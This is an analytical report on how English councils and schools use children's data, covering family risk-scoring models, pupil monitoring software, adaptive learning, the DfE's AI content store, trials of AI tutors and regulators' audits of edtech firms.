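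The Climbié case mainly shows that social workers need to see each other's information, which doesn't require a model to rank anyone. Leeds and Stockport councils worked with the non-profit Social Finance on a tool called Family Context, because staff spent much of their time searching for information about families. The tool shows them, for instance, when a service was last in contact with a family. It makes no predictions, so the What Works results aren't evidence against it, though a mistake in one service's records can still mislead everyone who sees them.

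### Software that reads what pupils type

Schools also use software to monitor pupils online. According to defenddigitalme, it can analyse everything a pupil types or receives on screen, sometimes including passwords. Some products capture text every thirty seconds until the pupil stops typing or does something else. They compare the text with thousands of keywords, in some cases using AI, and can label the pupil as a possible danger to themselves or others, or as at risk of radicalisation. The software may send text captured offline once the device reconnects.

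The monitoring can continue at home in the evening, at weekends and in the summer holidays while a pupil is logged in to the school's network or her school Google account. It can also cover a family's own laptop if the school's software is on it. Defenddigitalme told MPs that the pandemic had greatly extended this surveillance, because so many children were working at home, and that most families did not know about it.

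If a girl doing homework at ten at night types a message to a friend saying that she wants to die, then deletes it, monitoring software can still pick up the words and alert the teacher responsible for safeguarding. That might save her life, especially if she has told nobody. The same keywords could flag a boy writing an essay about *Romeo and Juliet*, and most pupils who look up a terrorist group are probably doing their history homework. As with the councils' scores, most alerts will be false if real danger is rare enough.

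A teacher can at least read the boy's essay and see that he is fine. Monitoring software flagged him for something he wrote, whereas a council's model may flag a child because families with similar records had problems in the past. But to find the few pupils who need help, the school has to read every pupil's private writing, including things they decided not to send.

Defenddigitalme said that the online monitoring of pupils had no clear basis in law. It objected to the councils' risk scores on different grounds, saying that councils were under pressure to use unreliable and possibly biased tools, and it quoted a warning about "life and death consequences".

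The legal complaint seems too strong for monitoring during school hours. The DfE had already told schools in its statutory safeguarding guidance, *Keeping Children Safe in Education*, to have appropriate filters and monitoring systems, so a school could reasonably argue that it was carrying out a public task. But defenddigitalme pointed out that the guidance did not explain how to comply with privacy and communications law, or set rules for monitoring at home. A school would find it much harder to justify reading a pupil's messages on her parents' laptop during the summer holidays.

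The group proposed a statutory code of practice for monitoring software, which the government would write after consulting companies and civil society. The code could set out when monitoring must stop and what schools must tell parents. The government would still face a hard choice about evenings and weekends, when schools have the least justification for reading what pupils write but a child may be most alone. In 2023 the DfE published standards for filtering and monitoring, under which schools should review their systems every year, but these are not a statutory code.

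### What families can find out

Hackney did not tell families that it was analysing their data. In 2015 it said that informing them could prejudice the process. It later refused to say which datasets the system used because Xantura considered the information commercially sensitive, although the company eventually dropped its objection.

The first reason makes some sense. A parent who is hurting a child might hide the signs if he learned that the council had flagged him. But a council would not warn any particular family by announcing that it combines exclusion records with police records.

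Gillies and colleagues found similar secrecy when they sent freedom of information requests to councils. Only 76 of the 149 English councils said they used data analytics in children's services. Yet the government's Troubled Families programme paid councils by results for helping households with several problems, and every council taking part had to link records to find those households and claim the money. Thurrock wrote that it used no data for predictive analytics in children's services, but Xantura's website presented the council as a case study. Stockport said answering would mean searching 624 dashboard views by hand.

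The figure of 76 does not show how many councils score families, because some may have said yes when they had only matched a few spreadsheets, while others had sophisticated systems and said no. Gillies and colleagues concluded that few councils used purpose-built predictive models in child protection, but that many used some kind of family tracker. Dorset's dashboards, for example, gave 279 school staff access to sensitive family details and flags about individual children. The predictive scoring that Defend Digital Me warned about was therefore probably less common than the record linking that makes it possible.

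Besides its register of high-risk projects, defenddigitalme wants public bodies to record any large-scale linkage of data about individuals, particularly for predictions, and to keep the published entries up to date. It also wants councils to publish their impact assessments, how long they keep the data, and what they spend on analytics and algorithms. It would extend freedom of information law to companies doing this work for the state. Under that change, Xantura would have had to answer requests itself.

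These are good proposals, and the freedom of information survey is the best evidence for them. With a register, Hackney's residents could have looked up the pilot, its datasets and its cost while it was still running, without needing a local party and a newspaper to press the council for the details.

The demand for consent is harder to defend. defenddigitalme wants families to opt in before a council links pupil records with data brokers' files or other outside sources, "with exceptions" that the recommendation does not define. In a representative UK survey of 843 parents for *Red flags! Parents’ Perspectives on data led policy and practice*, only 14 per cent thought it acceptable to join up families' records without consent, and 81 per cent wanted governments to publicise the practice. But a parent who is abusing a child has a reason to refuse. If child protection is one of the exceptions,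 the rule would have little effect on systems like Hackney's. It would matter more for other uses, such as finding families who might fall behind with their council tax, which Hackney had also considered.

### Bias and labels that stay on the record

Defend Digital Me also warned of "hidden biases" in the algorithms that schools use. *Automating analysis*, a University of Oxford summary of a talk by Sanders, reports that none of the councils' models in the What Works trial showed systematic bias beyond what might already be in the data. But if teachers and police report poor families more readily than rich ones, a model trained on those reports will rate poor families as riskier, even if it adds no bias of its own.

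Hackney's figures can't show whether this happened there. Families on benefits accounted for 17 per cent of the alerts, but that means little without the share of all the families that received benefits. The council did not give the system data on race or religion, which may have seemed the fairest choice, so checking whether the alerts fell more heavily on some groups would have required a separate analysis.

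Defend Digital Me says that families have little remedy for mistakes or false opinions when a child is referred to Prevent, the government programme for stopping people from being drawn into terrorism. The group suspects that monitoring software leads to some of these referrals but does not know how many.

Data protection law lets people correct inaccurate information, but this right is hard to apply to a flag. If software labelled the *Romeo and Juliet* boy as a suicide risk on 3 May, the record that it did so is accurate, even though he was never at risk. He needs the school to note that a teacher checked and found nothing, and then to delete the flag. The safeguards for solely automated decisions probably won't help him, since a teacher decides how to respond to the alert. He or his parents could object to the monitoring itself, but only if they knew about it.

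*Red flags!* also includes interviews with 23 parents who had used family services. Some found that alerts stayed on their files after allegations proved unfounded, and that they could not get mistakes corrected. In one case, a record of missed medical appointments led to a child protection investigation, although the hospital had cancelled the appointments. Five parents had asked for their data, and none received all of it. The researchers recruited the parents through adverts, charities and word of mouth, so the interviews can't show how common such problems are. Most of the problems came from linked records and people's judgements, not from predictive models.

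But five of the mothers had avoided a service because they feared what it would do with their information, and one had not sought the mental health support she needed. This seriously weakens the councils' argument, because a system for finding families early does harm if it scares them away from doctors and schools.

### Councils in 2025 and 2026

The Department for Education has since accepted much of the criticism of risk scoring. Its *Guidance for developing data analytics tools* (2024) warns councils that recent evaluations have not shown machine learning to be effective at identifying risks to individual children. It tells them to avoid tools that automatically refer a "high risk" child for assessment before a professional has considered the evidence. It also suggests showing staff the facts behind a score but not the score itself, to avoid stigmatising the family, and giving the people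 affected a way to challenge a tool's output.

The guidance nearly meets several of Defend Digital Me's demands, but it is not statutory, so a council that ignores its advice on challenges breaks no new rule, and families gain no new right to enforce. It says that a data protection impact assessment is likely to be necessary, and that councils may choose to do a child rights impact assessment if it seems relevant.

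Councils' use of AI has meanwhile moved towards office work. The Local Government Association's *Data and digital maturity in children’s social care* (2026), a survey run with the DfE in November and December 2025, received replies from 110 of 151 councils. It found that 79 per cent used AI in children's services. Of these, 95 per cent used Copilot, Microsoft's general assistant, and 53 per cent used Magic Notes, a product designed for social work. Only 4 per cent of councils had an AI strategy specifically for children's services, though 38 per cent had one for the whole council.

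Nobody knows how many councils still score families, because there is no central register. Those that try will face some of Hackney's difficulties. Half the councils in the survey said that poor data quality hindered information sharing between their own services, and only 28 per cent recorded the NHS number, which helps to match a child's records, in all their early help cases. It remains hard for families to spot errors, because only 5 per cent of councils had technology that let parents view their children's care records, and 4 per cent had technology that let children see their own.

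## Adaptive learning software and generative AI in classrooms

Adaptive learning software chooses a pupil's next task using data on their earlier answers and behaviour. Its predictions, such as whether a pupil can add fractions, are usually much narrower than those of a council's risk model, but it makes them throughout the lesson for every child in the class. The company that sells the software can also use the same records to improve it. Defend Digital Me objects to both uses of the data. Since 2024 it has made similar objections to generative AI, which produces text, images or other content from patterns learned in large amounts of data.

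### How the software chooses a task

One well-known method in adaptive learning software is Bayesian knowledge tracing, which Albert Corbett and John Anderson developed at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s. The software estimates the probability that a pupil has learned each skill and updates it after every answer. The update uses three other numbers: how often pupils who have the skill answer wrongly, how often pupils who lack it guess correctly, and how often pupils learn it from a single question.

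Suppose the software thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a girl can add fractions. It assumes that pupils who can do so still get 10 per cent of questions wrong, and that those who can't get 20 per cent right by guessing. She gets one wrong. The chance that she has the skill is now:

0.5 × 0.1 ÷ (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.11

If pupils who lack the skill have a one in ten chance of learning it from each question, the estimated probability that this pupil has it rises to 0.20, and the software gives her something easier. A right answer instead of a wrong one would have raised the estimate to 0.84, and a second right answer would have taken it past 0.95, a common threshold for moving on to the next topic.

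The assumed rates come from other pupils' answers. This is roughly what Persson complained about in 2024 when she described "if then" logic that treats pupils like the others they match. If the girl is dyslexic and misreads many questions, she might get 40 per cent wrong even when she knows how to do them. If the formula used that rate, the same mistake would have left her estimate at 0.40, twice the software's figure. She gets more practice with fractions, although she needs a clearer layout.

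Teachers make this kind of mistake too, and a run of right answers would soon raise the girl's score. The harm is greater if her teacher uses the profile to choose her maths set, or if the profile carries over into the next school year. Choosing one exercise is hardly a significant decision in law, so the safeguards for solely automated decisions probably wouldn't apply. Her parents could ask to see the data and dispute it, but they would first have to know that the software had given her a score.

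### What companies do with the data

A company can also use the answers in pupils' profiles to improve its product. With data from thousands of children, it can estimate slip and guess rates more accurately. It can also show half the pupils a hint and the other half a worked example, and keep whichever helps more.

In its 2020 evidence to MPs, defenddigitalme quoted someone describing how to train an AI: "you use teachers and parents and schools to do that". The group objected that companies were collecting data every few seconds, or with every mouse click, from children who did not understand that this was happening. It also cited children's right to protection from economic exploitation under Article 32 of the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child. That article is mostly about child labour, so it is a stretch to apply it to data from a maths quiz. But the complaint about fairness doesn't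 depend on that article, because pupils have no say in the exchange, even if their school gets a cheaper or better product in return for their data.

The ICO's audits of education technology companies later confirmed much of what Defend Digital Me had described. According to Leiu's *ICO spotlight on Edtech*, a summary from the law firm Burges Salmon, most of the companies reused children's data for their own purposes, and several used it to train AI functions or adaptive learning components. Almost 70 per cent made their own decisions about at least some uses of the data, which gave them legal duties they had not recognised. Around 80 per cent had privacy information too vague to explain what their products did. Some of the companies' suppliers had terms that let the suppliers keep children's data to train AI.

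Almost half the edtech firms collected data that they did not need or could not justify. Turner's *ICO Finds Widespread Failings in How Edtech Firms Handle Children's Data* reports that this was particularly common among classroom learning apps, some of which collected pupils' ethnicity, health conditions or eligibility for free school meals. Turner also reports that one firm banned internal reuse of personal data and tested its products on synthetic records, so reuse isn't always necessary.

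The ICO's findings support Defend Digital Me's complaint that companies reuse pupils' data without proper permission. However, the ICO had received no evidence of actual harm to children and did not examine generative AI assistants, so schools can't use its findings to judge whether a particular chatbot is safe.

### The government's content store

In August 2024 the DfE announced plans for a £3 million "content store" of curriculum guidance, lesson plans and anonymised pupil assessments, which companies could use to train their AI tools. A further £1 million would go to people with ideas for using the store to reduce teachers' workload. *Pupils* (Morgan, 2025), a minister's written answer, describes the store as a data library paid for by the government's science department.

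The DfE had sensible reasons for wanting this. *Artificial intelligence in schools*, a post on the department's Education Hub blog, argues that AI can speed up marking and show teachers how each pupil is getting on, leaving them more time for the human side of teaching. A general chatbot may also have little information about what a class of eight-year-olds in England should have learned. The department's announcement reported that giving a model this kind of material raised its accuracy from 67 to 92 per cent in tests. The tests measured the software's output, so they don't show that pupils would learn more.

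The DfE and the company Faculty AI had built a proof of concept to test whether such a tool could work. It used pupils' written work, and schools asked parents to sign an intellectual property agreement. Pupils normally own the copyright in what they write, so the developers needed permission to use it.

In *New ministers are taking the lead on AI*, an article for Schools Week, Persson asked where the anonymised assessments would come from. She also wanted companies to prove that they had lawfully obtained the data already in their AI products before anyone added pupils' data. Her question about the assessments was a reasonable one to ask the DfE, which was collecting them. Her condition for companies would be much harder to meet, and might have excluded most of the leading developers of large models, because few publish a full account of their training data.

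Persson's best evidence came from the report on the proof of concept, which said that parents and schools should be told that "the removal of all PII is not guaranteed". PII, or personally identifiable information, is an American term. Persson noted that the report used it instead of "personal data", the term in UK law, which also covers information that identifies someone indirectly. She asked what that meant for the children whose parents had signed away their written work. If a nine-year-old writes about her weekend, she may mention her brother, her village and the hospital where she has treatment. Software could delete her name and still leave enough for a neighbour to recognise her, so the story would still be personal data even if the department had labelled it anonymised.

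Persson found no clear answer in either the parents' agreement or the DfE's privacy notice. A parent can license the copyright in her daughter's story, but the licence alone doesn't give anyone a lawful basis for using the personal data in it. The DfE might have relied on public task as its lawful basis, in which case the family would also have needed to know about the right to object. Removing a story from a model is hard once a company has trained the model on it, so parents needed to know beforehand whether they could change their minds.

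Citing research that the government published alongside the announcement, she added that most parents expected to be asked for permission. The science department (DSIT) had commissioned that study of parents and pupils, *Research on public attitudes towards the use of AI in education* (2024), with the DfE, so ministers had good notice of the problem.

Persson's last objection was that many products, including ChatGPT, required child users to be at least 13 and to have parental consent, which a school can't easily obtain in a way that leaves families free to refuse. This is a good reason for a teacher not to send a class of 11-year-olds to a consumer chatbot. It is a weaker objection to the content store, because a company could use the store to build a marking tool for teachers only.

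She also doubted that the project dealt with the causes of teachers' heavy workload, and wanted the money spent on staff and school infrastructure instead. Her 2024 remark that generative AI was losing its appeal to investors is now out of date. In the Education Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), a representative of the British Chambers of Commerce told MPs that 54 per cent of businesses were using AI, up from 35 per cent in 2025.

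The Department for Education (DfE) promised to use anonymised assessments and asked parents to sign an agreement, but admitted in its own report that anonymisation might fail. Its policy paper for schools, *Generative artificial intelligence (AI) in education*, says that any data entered into generative AI should not be identifiable, and that schools should not let anyone use pupils' work to train AI models without appropriate consent or a copyright exemption. That is close to what Persson wanted for the written work, although a school would find it hard to check what a supplier had done.

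The store has developed slowly. In June 2025 the DfE tested a prototype with teachers and technology companies at hackathons, short events for building and trying out software. The following month an MP was still asking for news of it in a debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 8th July 2025* (2025).

The UK government's progress page *AI in education*, which seems to date from late 2025, lists those hackathons as the latest step. It says the platform holds "educational content" and does not mention pupils' assessments, but this doesn't prove the department has dropped them.

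### Do AI tutors help pupils learn?

In 2020 defenddigitalme told MPs that the hype about educational technology far outweighed the evidence. Three randomised trials of AI tutors, reported in 2026, allow a better test of that claim, and their results are mixed.

Google DeepMind's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (2026) reports the best result. Pupils used Google's Gemini tutor in teacher-led sessions for eight weeks, and their maths scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations, enough to move an average pupil above about 60 per cent of her peers. Google equated the gain to more than a year of typical progress. However, stronger students gained most, so a tutor like this could raise the average while widening the gap between stronger and weaker pupils.

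In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) studied 18 middle schools in Tennessee that used Khan Academy, a website of lessons and exercises, with an AI tutor added. The gains were small and similar to those from Khan Academy alone. Pupils seldom used the tutor.

In *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring*, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared sections of the same course at a US university, with 30 instructors taking part. They found that access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, which would move an average student down to about the 36th percentile.

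The amount of use explains part of the difference. In Sierra Leone teachers led the sessions, while in Tennessee the tutor was available but most pupils did not use it. The Tennessee result therefore reflects the effect of offering pupils a tutor more than how well it teaches those who use it. Kester Brewin, who taught in secondary schools for 25 years, described to MPs how technology can go unused when teachers come back in September to find new equipment in the room and no instructions.

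Low use can't explain why the university students did worse. They may have let the tutor do work they needed to do themselves, which would help with an assignment but hurt in an exam. This is only a guess, but a teacher leading the session could prevent that kind of reliance. The results also depend on what each group would otherwise have had, because a tutor can add more where pupils get little individual help than where they already have good lessons and software. The trials also measured different things, since a maths test after eight weeks doesn't capture the same learning as a final university grade.

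The group's claim was too sweeping if it meant that no AI tutor had good evidence behind it. Google has an interest in its own product, but a randomised trial with a gain of 0.26 is much better evidence than a company's marketing. The claim still holds for most individual purchases. None of the three trials took place in England, and a good result for one tutor doesn't show that another works, or that the same one would work without a teacher leading the lesson.

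The Royal Statistical Society's *RSS Response AI and EdTech in Education*, submitted to the Education Committee in 2026, warned MPs not to treat AI and other classroom technology as the same thing, because there is much more evidence on the teaching value of non-AI technology. Researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute told the committee the same year that many technological interventions had limited evidence behind them. Both can be right, since decades of research on classroom software don't establish whether a particular app works.

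In January 2025 the DfE launched a pilot EdTech Evidence Board with the Chartered College of Teaching to work out how to build evidence on which products work well. In May it started a programme for schools to test products and share the results. Both could help address Defend Digital Me's complaint about the lack of evidence, but neither stops companies from selling untested products to schools.

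### What schools can check

Defenddigitalme argued in 2020 that schools could not properly inspect the software they bought. Developers build apps partly from other companies' code, so even they may not know everything their apps do. The group cited Oxford researchers who examined nearly a million apps in 2018 and found education apps among the worst for hidden trackers. It also quoted a London teacher who had assumed that school software had "all been properly regulated".

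The DfE's product safety standards for generative AI, updated on 19 January 2026, list 13 things that a safe product should do, according to Third Space Learning's *DfE Generative AI Product Safety Standards*. The company sells an AI maths tutor, so it has an interest in looking compliant. Its guide *Safe and effective use of generative AI in education* says that the standards require products to come with honest information about their purpose and evidence, filter and monitor what pupils see, keep logs, and alert the school's safeguarding lead to concerns. For example, if a boy told a homework chatbot that someone was hurting him, the message should reach a person at the school.

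These standards give a school good questions to ask a supplier but no way to test the answers. A company doesn't need the DfE's approval before it sells a product, and suppliers can add AI to software that a school already uses. In April 2026 an MP asked whether the DfE was ensuring that schools and parents knew about and consented to AI features in products such as Google Workspace before primary pupils could use them. Bailey (2026), in *Primary Education*, replied for the DfE that safety was its top priority in decisions about AI.

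An audit submitted to the Education Committee suggests that schools are right to be wary of suppliers' answers. Between September and December 2025, the EDDS Institute examined ten widely used platforms, comparing the companies' documents with how the systems behaved. Several companies could not produce basic evidence such as a data protection impact assessment or cybersecurity tests. Most did not clearly explain how their platforms generated outputs or what data they used. Some companies with impressive paperwork lacked working safeguards, while some technically sound products were poorly managed, so a school can't rely on paperwork or technical quality alone.

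The institute did not measure whether pupils learned anything, and its submission gives few exact counts. It also recommends independent audits, which is work it does itself. But its findings are more credible because they are similar to the ICO's. Like the ICO, it did not name the companies, so a school can't tell from the submission whether its maths platform was one of the ten.

### What parents and pupils think

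Parents seem more willing to accept AI for administration than for teaching. Persson cited a 2019 survey by the innovation charity Nesta in which 75 per cent of parents were happy for schools to use AI for timetabling, while a smaller majority, 55 per cent, supported using it to adjust the pace of a child's learning. The survey was done before most parents had used a chatbot.

Connected by Data's *Generative AI in Education* describes workshops that schools could run themselves to collect pupils' views. Views collected before 15 December 2025 would contribute to a report for the ministers, experts and companies at the DfE's international summit on AI in education in January 2026. Schools can also use the materials to let pupils discuss local decisions, which fits the group's argument that children have a right to be heard.

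In 5Rights Foundation's *Social media style design is already in the classroom new research finds*, children said that schools rarely told them what data classroom technology collected, how long it was kept or who could see it. The King's Trust, a youth charity, told MPs that 53 per cent of the 2,000 young people it surveyed felt they had been left to work out AI on their own. The first finding is close to what Defend Digital Me has said for years. The second is a call for more help with AI, which a school could not provide just by restricting its use.

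### The Education Committee's inquiry

The Education Committee's *The use of Artificial Intelligence and EdTech in Education* covers much of what the group works on, including children's digital rights, safeguarding, inequality and assessment. The committee took written evidence until 10 April 2026 and held public hearings in July, September and October. Persson did not testify at any of them, and it is unclear whether the group sent written evidence. Its concerns could still reach the committee through other witnesses. Neil Selwyn of Monash University, whose doubts about classroom technology the group had quoted to MPs in 2020, appeared in July, and Ofqual's chief regulator appeared in September.

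Persson's most recent prominent comments came that summer, when the ICO published its audits. She told Schools Week that children were "paying the price for a lack of technology standards and enforcement across education", and that many schools lacked the capacity to investigate products themselves. She welcomed the audits but wanted more done. She had been making much the same argument since 2020, and the regulator had since supplied much of the evidence for it.
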